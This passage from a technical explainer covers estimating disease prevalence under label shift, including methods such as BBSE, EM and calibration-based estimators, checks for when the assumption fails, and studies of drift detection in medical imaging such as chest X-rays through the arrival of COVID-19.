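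1. **Find the source share.** EM needs to know what share of new cases the scores already reflect, although the source data contain none. A reference set stands in for the new class. If known cases have an average familiarity of 0.90 and reference cases 0.20, the scores are consistent with a known share s that satisfies s = 0.90s + 0.20(1 − s), so s is two thirds.
2. **Run EM.** This works as it does without a new class, and the user can add a prior on the known classes, as in MAPLS.
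3. **Correct the new share.** Familiarity scores are rarely well calibrated, so Ye and colleagues apply what amounts to Rogan and Gladen's formula. If the target average is 0.83, the known share is (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 90%, which leaves 10% for the new class.

Nobody has examples of the new class in advance, so the researchers made the reference set by blending source images with random noise. The correction assumes that real new cases have the same average familiarity score as these noisy images. If patients with the new condition averaged 0.50 instead of 0.20, the target average would be 0.86, and the correction would estimate their share at 5.7% instead of 10%. The correction also only works if all known classes have the same average familiarity score or the mix of known classes has not changed.

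Ye and colleagues tried five familiarity scores. The next table gives the mean squared errors in the weights when the known classes shifted moderately (α = 1) and the new images resembled the known ones. The methods in the first two rows don't account for the new class.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 50% new | 9% new | 1% new | CIFAR-100: 50% new | 9% new | 1% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.309 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.659 | 0.138 | 0.207 |
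| EM | 0.280 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 1.006 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| With OpenMax | 0.066 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.479 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| With highest logit | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.358 | 0.073 | 0.145 |
| With ReAct | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.379 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| With nearest neighbours | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.884 | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| With ASH | 0.284 | 0.103 | 0.619 | 0.406 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Allowing for a new class helped most when half of the target images came from it. When only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images were new, ignoring the new class gave smaller errors than using any of the five scores. Nearest neighbours was the best of the five on CIFAR-10 when 50% or 9% of the images were new, but the worst on CIFAR-100 at every share. Each setting used three networks, so small differences in the table mean little.

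Adjusting for the estimated class shares hardly improved classification, raising accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. The choice of familiarity score mattered far more. Under the same moderate shift, with 9% of images from outside the known classes, CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 71% with ASH to 86% with OpenMax.

### What softmax scores can reveal

A hospital that receives only softmax scores from its vendor cannot use most of these tools. PULSE trains its second network on the scans, and most of the five familiarity scores use the classifier's internal features. Even the highest logit cannot be recovered, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged.

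A drop in the highest softmax score can be a sign of unfamiliar cases. But a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, and no single cut-off suits every dataset. Garg and colleagues tested three methods that use fixed cut-offs on confidence or similar measures, and on CIFAR-100 they recognised only 1% to 16% of the unfamiliar cases.

A test on the predicted labels might not detect the change either. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the rise from 17% to 20.3% has a p-value of about 0.06. If the classifier flagged 17% of new-condition patients instead of half, the positive rate would stay at 17% no matter how many of them there were.

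The full scores can sometimes show that no mix of the known classes fits the new data. In the earlier histogram example, 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones scored in the middle bin, and 60% and 10% in the high bin. If all patients with the new condition scored in the middle bin, the second hospital would have 28.9% of its patients in that bin and 13.5% in the high one. Under label shift, the first figure would mean that 89% of patients were ill, and the second that 7% were. These estimates conflict, so something other than prevalence has changed. It need not be a new condition, since a bad scanner could also cause such a mismatch.

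If the new patients' scores look like a mix of ill and healthy patients' scores, there is no mismatch to find. In the opening example, this happens if four sevenths of them score like ill patients and three sevenths like healthy ones. The scores then fit a prevalence of 14.7% exactly, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the error.

Fully diagnosing a random sample of patients can reveal a condition the model never saw, provided that doctors recognise it as new. If 10% of patients have the condition, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 39%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 diagnoses.

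## How can one tell that the label-shift assumption has failed?

Under label shift, the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. If either changes, the prevalence formula still returns a number that usually looks plausible. Suppose prevalence at the second hospital stays at 10%, and the hospital keeps using the original sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 in the formula.

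| What changes | Positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 15% | 7.1% |
| Specificity falls to 0.80 | 26% | 22.9% |
| Both fall | 24% | 20% |

In the last row, a much worse classifier produces exactly the same positive rate as a doubling of prevalence would. Specificity matters more than sensitivity when few patients are ill, as it does for errors in measuring the two rates. At a prevalence of 10%, each point of lost specificity adds 1.3 points to the estimate, while each point of lost sensitivity subtracts only 0.14. A false rise in estimated prevalence is therefore more likely to come from a change among healthy patients than from one among ill patients.

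### What changes the error rates

A change in referrals can lower specificity, just as a new or damaged scanner can. If local doctors start to send patients with other lung diseases, these patients count as healthy for the classifier's purposes, but their scans look more suspicious.

The mix of cases within a class can also change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of ecologists who count plankton in broad groups. A group often becomes more common because one species in it has multiplied, which changes what the average member looks like. The same can happen with a disease when the proportion of mild to severe cases changes.

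A change in labelling can make the estimate wrong without changing the classifier's outputs. Suppose doctors begin to count borderline cases as ill, which raises prevalence from 10% to 15% by the new definition. The scans are the same as before, so the classifier still flags 17% of patients and the estimate stays at 10%. A hospital can check for this by asking its current doctors to relabel some old scans.

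Changes that break the label-shift assumption often accompany a real change in prevalence. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. The assumption therefore did not hold exactly, even though an epidemic is the standard example of label shift.

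### One positive rate, two prevalences

If the classifier flags 24% of patients, then 20% are ill under label shift, but only 13.1% are ill if flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as before. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) organises prevalence estimation around this choice of assumption. An analyst first labels a sample of source data and estimates how scores relate to true classes. The analyst then assumes that one part of this relationship also holds in the target data. This part can be the distribution of scores within each class, which is the label-shift assumption, or the *calibration curve*, which gives the share of cases with each score that belong to a given class.

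With the classifier in the running example, each extra percentage point in the positive rate adds 1.43 points to the estimated prevalence under label shift, but only 0.45 points under a stable calibration curve. The estimate under a stable calibration curve can never be below 2.4% or above 47%, because those are the shares of ill patients among the unflagged and the flagged.

The calibration curve can also change under covariate shift. Suppose the classifier flags two kinds of scan, and 70% of patients with the first kind are ill, compared with 24% of those with the second. If the two kinds are equally common, 47% of flagged patients are ill. If the first kind becomes more common, that percentage rises, even though the chance of illness given the scan has not changed.

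To measure the error caused by choosing the wrong assumption, Wu and Resnick simulated source and target datasets of 20,000 cases each, with a strong and a weak classifier, and labelled up to 2,000 of the source cases.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True target prevalence | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
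| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by three to seven points and the weak one by 36 to 65. A hospital that cannot decide between the assumptions can therefore reduce the error from a wrong choice by using a better classifier, and it needs neither assumption if the classifier makes no mistakes on either population.

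Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022, on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. Their classifier was the Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. They calibrated it on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. Sampling error was small, but the estimates clearly differed depending on which of the two assumptions was used. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other.

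In May 2022, an update to the Perspective API gave many comments much lower scores. Although Wu and Resnick calibrated the old and new versions separately on the same labelled comments, the label-shift estimates dropped as soon as the new version came in, while those based on the calibration curve barely moved. Users probably did not become more polite at the same moment, so this result favours the calibration curve. The causal argument also favours it, because a comment's words cause readers to find it toxic.

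Wu and Resnick turn this into a general check, in which one runs two independent classifiers and prefers the assumption under which their prevalence estimates agree. Suppose prevalence at the second hospital has doubled under label shift, and a second classifier there, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.95, flags 23% of patients. The label-shift formula estimates prevalence at 20% from either classifier, while assuming stable calibration gives 13.1% from the first and 16.1% from the second.

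However, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a quarter of the ill patients had a mild form that looked healthy to both classifiers, the label-shift formula would give the same wrong estimate, 15%, for both.

### Looking for spare equations

With two classes and two predicted labels, there is one positive rate and one unknown prevalence. Every positive rate from 10% to 80% corresponds to some prevalence, so the equation always fits within that range. The same is true with more classes, as long as there are as many predicted labels as classes and the confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE-soft has no extra equations for checking the fit either, because it uses one average score per class.

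The only warning is then an impossible answer, such as a negative prevalence, so a hospital should record the raw estimate before clipping it.

Full scores provide more equations than unknowns. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new scanner moves some healthy patients' scores from the low range to the middle range. For 500 target patients, the table shows the best-fitting mixture of the two source classes, which has a prevalence of 16.5%.

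| Score | Ill, source | Healthy, source | Expected patients at 16.5% ill | Observed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% | 300 | 275 |
| Middle | 30% | 20% | 108 | 150 |
| High | 60% | 10% | 91 | 75 |

The estimate of 16.5% is wrong, but this time the data give it away. No mixture of the source classes puts 30% of patients in the middle range without putting far too many in the high one. The chi-square statistic for the difference between the last two columns is 21. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of score ranges minus the number of classes, here one, so anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (This treats the source percentages as exact. With a small source sample, the threshold should be higher.)

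Lipton and colleagues describe a more general version that compares whole inputs, or features computed from them. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the importance weights as usual.
2. Give each labelled source case the weight of its class, so that the source data should resemble the target data.
3. Measure the remaining distance between the two with a kernel, as in the maximum mean discrepancy.

The formula for that discrepancy stays the same, except that each source case counts in proportion to its weight. If label shift holds, the discrepancy should be no larger than expected from the two sample sizes and the error in the weights. To find this expected size, the hospital can repeatedly draw labelled source cases in the estimated proportions, treat them as target data and run the whole procedure on them.

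The check would nearly always pass if its only feature were the predicted label, because BBSE sets its weights to make the predicted labels match. A mismatch is more likely to show up in features from inside the network or from a separate network.

Passing the check means the target data look like some mixture of the source classes. Label shift implies this, but other changes can produce it too. If 20% of the target patients are ill but a quarter of those have scans just like those of healthy people, the target data perfectly match a mixture with 15% ill, whatever features the hospital uses. A change in labelling also passes, because the scans have not changed. In a small sample, the check may also lack the power to detect a mismatch.

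A failed check of the label-shift assumption does not determine what to do, because the mismatch may be too slight to affect the classifier. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift can be a good approximation even when it is not exactly true, and they recommend their method as one of the first things to try in that case. How good the approximation must be depends on how much the prevalence has changed.

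Suppose specificity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85. If 20% of patients are ill, the label-shift estimate is 25.7%, which is closer to the truth than assuming prevalence is still 10%. If 10% are ill, the estimate is 16.4%, and assuming no change would be exactly right. The label-shift estimate and the assumption of no change are equally wrong when prevalence is 16%. Correcting for label shift with a slightly wrong model therefore helps when the real shift is large but makes the estimate worse when it is small.

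### Assuming less

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that are weaker than label shift. All of them ask for something in return.

The mildest relaxation of the assumption, which Garg and colleagues call *relaxed label shift*, allows the distribution within each class to move by a limited amount. The prevalence estimate then becomes a range. If the second hospital believes that sensitivity and specificity have each moved by at most five percentage points, a positive rate of 24% is compatible with any prevalence from 12.9% to 27.1%. This range is about as wide as the 95% interval for sampling error with 500 target patients, but more patients would not narrow it. Someone also has to choose the limit, which Garg and colleagues say is hard to verify with finite samples.

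*Generalised label shift*, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed in 2020, requires only that some representation of the input has the same distribution within each class in the source and target data. The scans may change if the change does not affect the representation. But someone has to find such a representation without target labels, and matching its overall distribution across the two datasets does not work. If 10% of source patients and 20% of target patients are ill, a network that gives both groups the same overall distribution has to make some ill target patients look like healthy source patients.

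*Sparse joint shift*, from Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2022, lets the classes change together with a few features, such as age, while everything else keeps its distribution given the class and those features. To see why this helps, suppose the classifier makes more mistakes on older patients. In the source data it has these error rates:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
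|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.85 | 0.95 | 50 | 600 |
| Older | 0.75 | 0.80 | 50 | 300 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.90 | 100 | 900 |

Suppose a hospital has 300 younger patients, of whom 20 are ill, and 700 older ones, of whom 100 are ill. The classifier flags 31 of the younger patients and 195 of the older ones, or 22.6% of all patients. The ordinary formula gives a prevalence of 18%. Applying it separately in each age group gives 6.7% and 14.3%, which combine to the true figure of 12%.

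Allowing for age raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.3 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. The hospital also now has only 50 ill source patients in each age group from whom to measure sensitivity, which adds more sampling error. It must also know that age is the feature that matters, or search for that feature. If every feature were allowed to change along with the class, the assumption would not rule out any shift.

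The same approach works for hidden types of disease. González and colleagues observe that a change in the mix of subclasses becomes ordinary label shift once the subclasses have their own labels. A hospital could treat mild and severe disease as two classes if its source data include enough cases of each and the classifier's scores can tell them apart.

### What happens when several things change at once

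González and colleagues tested standard estimators on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, classed as positive or negative. They trained on 5,000 reviews and tested on samples of 500. They could vary the share of books to change the inputs separately from the share of positive reviews. The table gives average errors in percentage points for classifiers trained on 50% positive reviews.

| Rise in the share of books | Positive reviews in the test data | Classify and count | BBSE, hard outputs | Average score | EM |
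|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| None | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 points | 50% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 points | 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 points | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| 100 points | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

EM did well when only the class mix changed, and even when the share of book reviews rose by 50 points. When a classifier trained only on electronics reviews was applied only to book reviews, EM had the largest error of the four methods. It estimated a change of about 20 points in the share of positive reviews, although that share had not changed.

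Averaging the scores was the most accurate method whenever the share of positive reviews stayed at 50%. González and colleagues take this as support for the theory that stable calibration suits covariate shift. But this test favors averaging, because averaged scores tend to stay near the training prevalence, which was the correct answer here, and even a constant estimate of 50% would have had no error.

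In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the positive class. Two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books, and the researchers varied the share of positives in the test data by adding or removing positive book reviews. The methods that correct for label shift became less accurate than under pure label shift, while the two uncorrected methods, counting and averaging, became more accurate. When few positive book reviews were left, most positives were about electronics. The classifier missed more of these, which partly offset its tendency to overcount positives when they are rare. González and colleagues conclude that correction can do harm when the classes themselves change, and that no general method reliably identifies the kind of shift from unlabelled data.

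*RLSbench* reports more favourable results, but it mostly measures classification accuracy. Garg and colleagues built 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets, including satellite images, tumour slides from different hospitals and patient records from different years. The inputs within each class differed between source and target in ways that arise naturally, and the researchers also changed the class mix. They tested 13 methods for *domain adaptation*, which use unlabelled target data to adapt a classifier.

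Most of these methods beat an unadapted classifier when the class mix was stable, but on images nearly all did worse than it when the mix changed severely. Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. During training, they balanced the classes in the source data and, using predicted labels, in the target data. After training, they estimated the target prevalences with methods such as RLLS and maximum likelihood, and adjusted the classifier's scores to match. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by two to ten percentage points when the mix changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when the mix stayed the same.

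Adjusting the scores slightly reduced accuracy for three of the methods when the class mix had changed little or not at all. This fits the calculation above, in which correcting is worthwhile only if the real shift is large enough. The loss also depended on how the images had changed, and there was none for some of the milder changes, such as collecting the same kind of photographs again.

Adapting the classifier first also improved the prevalence estimates for images and tables, though not for text. A network adapted to a new scanner makes errors more like those it made on the old one, so its confusion matrix transfers better. The two methods from Tachet des Combes and colleagues improved on the versions without class weights, but they often did worse than the unadapted classifier when the class mix changed severely. Standard methods with the two simple corrections did better.

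Garg and colleagues warn that good results on a benchmark may not carry over to a particular application, and they leave open how label-shift estimators behave mathematically when the assumption fails. Many papers on new estimators still don't address that question. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, from 2026, tests its method only on simulated label shift and leaves relaxed label shift to future work.

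### Two hundred diagnoses

Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample, from one of the target datasets, to see which properties really stayed the same. The second hospital could choose 80 flagged patients and 120 unflagged ones at random and diagnose them fully. On average, it would find these numbers of ill patients:

| What happened | Ill among 80 flagged | Ill among 120 unflagged | True prevalence |
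|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 53 | 6 | 20% |
| Stable calibration | 38 | 3 | 13.1% |
| Bad scanner, prevalence unchanged | 27 | 3 | 10% |

The first column is the most useful for telling the three explanations apart. Chance typically moves these counts by four or five patients, so the sample would usually be large enough to distinguish label shift from the other two explanations. Distinguishing stable calibration from the bad scanner is harder and would take about 100 flagged patients for an 80% chance of success.

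The same diagnoses also estimate prevalence directly, without any assumption about how the two hospitals differ. If 53 of the 80 flagged patients and 6 of the 120 others are ill, the estimate is 0.24 × 53/80 + 0.76 × 6/120, or 19.7%. Its standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 200 patients chosen without regard to their flags.

It is easy to overestimate sensitivity from such a sample, because the hospital deliberately oversampled flagged patients. The classifier flagged 53 of the 59 ill patients in the sample, or 90%. Scaling the sample up to all patients gives 15.9% ill and flagged and 3.8% ill and unflagged, so sensitivity is about 81%.

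The hospital therefore hardly needs the label-shift formula for a single estimate. The formula becomes useful in the following months, when the hospital has new scans every day but cannot diagnose 200 extra patients each time. If the error rates in the sample match the old ones, the hospital can use the formula with more confidence until something else changes. If they don't match, it can replace the old rates with the new ones, although the new sensitivity is uncertain by about six points because the sample had only six ill patients among the unflagged.

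## What has been found in medical imaging and diagnosis?

In most tests on medical images, researchers change the mix of patients in stored data. Like the artificial-prevalence protocol, this lets them check estimates against a known prevalence but favours methods that assume label shift. Few studies have followed a classifier as the mix of patients changed in practice.

### What happens when nobody adjusts for prevalence

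*ESR Essentials*, a 2025 guide to performance metrics for radiologists, gives the example of an approved program that detects unexpected blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If 3% of a hospital's patients have such a clot, 63% of the program's alarms would be false. If 10% do, only 32% would be false. The program's accuracy would be about 95% in both cases, so a hospital could not detect the difference from accuracy alone.

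Godau and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of ignoring a change in prevalence on 30 medical image-classification tasks. They resampled the test sets so that the largest class was between one and ten times as common as the smallest. The scores became less well calibrated, the decision threshold was no longer optimal, and earlier performance figures became unreliable. Accuracy on the development data differed from accuracy on the resampled data by up to 18 percentage points without recalibration and by up to 41 points with it.

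The bell-curve classifier from earlier examples shows how recalibration can make accuracy less predictable. Suppose its developer tests it on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, then adjusts it for a hospital where only one patient in 11 is ill.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on the balanced test set | Accuracy at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
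| After adjusting | 49% | 98% | 74% | 94% |

The adjustment reduces errors at the hospital but appears harmful on the balanced test set. A developer who judged the adjusted classifier on that test set would probably reject it.

Godau and colleagues recommend *expected cost*, a metric that uses the prevalences at the new site. For two classes, it is

prevalence × share of ill patients missed × cost of a missed case + (1 − prevalence) × share of healthy patients flagged × cost of a false alarm

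If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier in the running example has an expected loss of 0.27 at the first hospital and 0.44 at the second. The second hospital can calculate its figure before it has diagnosed anyone, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals.

Expected cost is part of a five-step workflow:

1. Estimate how common each class is at the new site, for example from medical records, epidemiological studies or the classifier's outputs.
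2. Recalibrate the scores on labelled source data, giving each case its class's importance weight.
3. Calculate the performance metric with the new prevalences.
4. Choose the decision rule that is best for that metric.
5. Test the adjusted classifier on external data.

The workflow lowered expected cost by 25% on average. Few researchers seem to do anything similar, since only one of the 53 papers that Godau and colleagues surveyed mentioned recalibration.

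However, they gave the workflow either the true prevalence or a deliberately altered one, so their experiments did not test whether a hospital can estimate the prevalence from its classifier's outputs. The later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), which also uses 30 medical tasks, addresses this gap. It reports that data-driven methods can estimate prevalences accurately and reliably. Evidence is still missing for hospitals whose images also differ in ways other than prevalence.

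### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

The COVID-19 epidemic provided a test that nobody had designed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared four ways of noticing a change:

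- tracking the classifier's AUROC, which requires labels
- BBSD on its 14 output scores
- a test on the images, which a separate network had compressed to 512 numbers each
- a test on the compressed images and the output scores together

For the COVID-19 epidemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one. Each period normally lasted 30 days, with a 30-day gap between them. The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Some delay was likely with periods this long, and the researchers sometimes had to extend a period to reach 500 X-rays because the hospitals took fewer early in the epidemic.

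Label shift does not affect the AUROC, so the steady AUROC does not show that the classifier was still safe to use as before. The alarm was also hard to interpret, because the data contained a new disease as well as a new mix of old ones, and the test could not distinguish the two changes. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, rapidly became more common from March 2020, while patients with other diseases stayed away. Kore and colleagues report the epidemic results only for the combined test, so it is unclear whether BBSD would have raised the alarm by itself.

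The researchers tested BBSD separately on artificial changes, using 4,000 source and 4,000 target images. They replaced between 5% and 50% of the target sample with images of patients from one group, such as men or people over 65. BBSD was nearly as sensitive as the combined test, which was usually the best.

Sensitivity varied a lot between groups. The combined test detected a shift when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the groups started at different sizes. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the 30% replacement raised their share only to 73%. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) was easier to detect than one in outpatients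 (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and worry that monitoring may protect some groups of patients better than others.

Detection also depended on sample size. When X-rays of men replaced part of the sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, even at the largest change. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once X-rays of men had replaced 40% of the sample. At 100 scans a day, collecting 4,000 takes 40 days. The epidemic triggered an alarm with only 500 images, so it must have changed the X-rays and scores far more than the shift in the ratio of men to women did.

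These figures may understate how well BBSD can perform, because Kore and colleagues used only the maximum mean discrepancy, which did worse than separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests in Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark.

### Changes that the outputs do not show

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on photographs from several Californian hospitals. The full dataset had 130,486 images from 31,805 patients. Their output-based test, MUKS, is softmax BBSD with a Bonferroni correction. They compared it with a domain classifier and a kernel test learned by a neural network.

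The source data contained all kinds of patients, but the target data contained only one kind. The table shows both the network's error rates for disease serious enough to need a referral and the results of the output-based test on up to 500 target images.

| Target patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Did the output-based test detect the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no shift) | 66% | 98% | False alarms in about 5% of tests |
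| Women only | 66% | 98% | No |
| Latin American patients only | 66% | 98% | No |
| Patients with another eye disease only | 82% | 96% | Every time, even with 100 images |

The domain classifier detected all three shifts, but it had to be trained on images from the new population. Even with 30,000 training images, its detection rate for the women-only shift was 79%. Koch and colleagues count its greater sensitivity to shift as an advantage. For a hospital mainly concerned with errors, the output-based test looks better than its detection rate suggests, because the two shifts it missed did not change diagnostic sensitivity or specificity.

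That will not always be true. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, and the output-based test lost power quickly when the researchers weakened a shift in image quality. All their main shifts were extreme, with every target patient coming from a single group. A real hospital is more likely to see a group grow from 10% of its patients to 20%.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, directly studied the link between alarms and harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in contrast, and ran two public classifiers on them. Tests on a classifier's internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, and tests on its outputs for 52%. They also altered the features only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. The feature test raised an alarm in all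 six of these cases and the output test in none.

Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The change in a classifier's average output probabilities predicted the increase in this score better than any other signal they tried, while the two feature-based signals did no better than guessing the average. However, a feature-based signal best predicted losses in AUROC. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum quality the researchers had set in advance, and software filters only roughly imitate a new scanner.

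### Is label shift plausible between hospitals?

Label shift is more plausible when the label records a disease that affects the image than when someone derives the label from the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* suggests telling these cases apart by asking whether the label would change if someone edited the image before it was labelled. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, but a biopsy result would not. Labels taken from radiology reports, as in the study by Kore and colleagues, are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests or the patient's history.

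Biopsy labels alone don't ensure label shift, because it also matters how patients entered the dataset. If a hospital selects patients by diagnosis, for example by collecting equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the images within each class stay representative, and the result is label shift. But doctors usually biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious. The benign lesions in a biopsy dataset therefore look more suspicious than most benign lesions, and a classifier's specificity will be lower there than among skin lesions in general.

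Suppose a classifier flags 90% of melanomas in both biopsy data and an ordinary clinic, but flags 40% of benign lesions in the biopsy data and only 5% in the clinic. If 2% of the clinic's lesions are melanomas, the classifier flags 6.7% of all lesions there. Rogan and Gladen's formula with the biopsy error rates then estimates the prevalence of melanoma as (0.067 − 0.40) / 0.50, or −67%, which is impossible. The reverse error is more dangerous because the estimate is believable. If a referral centre has 20% melanomas and the same error rates as the biopsy data, but uses the clinic's error rates in the formula, it gets an estimate of 53%.

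Differences in patients' other illnesses can have a similar effect. The results of Koch and colleagues imply that roughly 40% of the patients with another eye disease needed a referral for retinopathy, compared with about 10% of the rest. At a clinic that saw only patients with another eye disease, the network would flag about 35%. The formula with the overall sensitivity and specificity would turn this into an estimate of 52%, which is 12 points too high, because the network catches more of the disease in these patients than in others. A planner would still be better off using this estimate than assuming the 14% referral rate in the original data, which is further from the truth.

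When the scanner changes, correcting for label shift can be worse than doing nothing. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested BBSE on images of blood cells from a different scanner, under 18 mixes of cell types. Correction lowered macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight, in all 18 cases, by an average of 0.035. The paper's explanation is that the classifier performed so poorly on the new scanner's images that the estimates of the class mix were unreliable, and that the correction also favoured the classes it estimated to be common. The second effect would lower macro-F1 even with perfect estimates, because it hurts rare classes, as it did with the rare kinds of land in the satellite image. The results are therefore strong evidence against using BBSE to correct for a change of scanner, but they do not show how inaccurate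 its estimates were.

A method called UPA makes the opposite assumption, that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents it as a way to correct for a new scanner without labels. If the second hospital's classifier flags 24% of patients instead of 17%, BBSE estimates that more patients are ill, while UPA treats the rise as an effect of the scanner and adjusts the scores to match the old ones.

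Each method can therefore do harm where the other would be right. Suppose prevalence has doubled to 20%, and someone moves the cut-off until the bell-curve classifier flags 17% of patients again. The classifier would then miss about 67 of every 200 ill patients instead of 40. The UPA paper describes stable prevalence as a reasonable assumption in screening programmes, where similar sites usually have similar rates of disease. It advises against using UPA when the cause of the shift is unknown, and the same advice would suit BBSE. Hospitals often have information that helps identify the cause, such as the date they replaced a scanner.

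### Estimates without later diagnoses

The most convincing test would be to estimate prevalence every month from the outputs of a classifier in clinical use, then compare the estimates with the patients' eventual diagnoses. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Alexandari and colleagues compared estimates with known labels in their retinal experiments, but they used resampled images.

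Researchers who need a prevalence often assume one instead of estimating it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* measured a program's sensitivity on 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, then applied it to 13,802 X-rays from general referrals. Nobody knew how many of those patients had cancer, so the researchers assumed 1%, or 138 people, based on earlier studies and audits. The estimated number of true alarms is proportional to this assumption, so if the true figure were 0.5%, the share of alarms that are correct would be half what they calculated. All 1,282 cancers were visible on the X-ray, so the measured sensitivity may be too high for patients whose tumours are harder to see.

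*An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* instead recalculates how a test for bloodstream infections would perform if the share of positive cultures were anywhere from 5% to 15%. It holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is the label-shift assumption. The paper says that this calculation cannot replace a trial in another population.

Later diagnoses are not always a reliable standard either. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses records from intensive care units in which an outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. Hospitals differ in how readily they order tests, so their recorded outcomes are not directly comparable. The problem is worse if doctors use the classifier's output to decide whom to test. If the second hospital followed up only its 240 flagged patients, it would find 160 who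 were ill and record a prevalence of 16%. The correct estimate of 20% would then look wrong, because the 40 ill patients the classifier missed would not be recorded as ill.

Programs that work without a radiologist widen this gap. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software alone reports the normal X-rays, hospitals can no longer compare its reports with a radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software reports as normal. This would reveal some missed cases, but not those a radiologist would also miss.

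Kore and colleagues also warn that a hospital may keep auditing the old mix of patients after the real mix has changed. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of men and 20% of women wrong, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, measuring an error rate of 11%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true rate is 19%, but the audit will still give 11%. The hospital can use a test on unlabelled data to detect when it needs to change the mix of patients it checks.

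### What manufacturers must do after approval

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation makes monitoring the manufacturer's duty. Koch and colleagues set out in 2024 how this would apply to a program that grades retinal images:

- Under Article 83, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system for as long as the device is in use, update its analysis of benefits and risks, and take corrective action where necessary.
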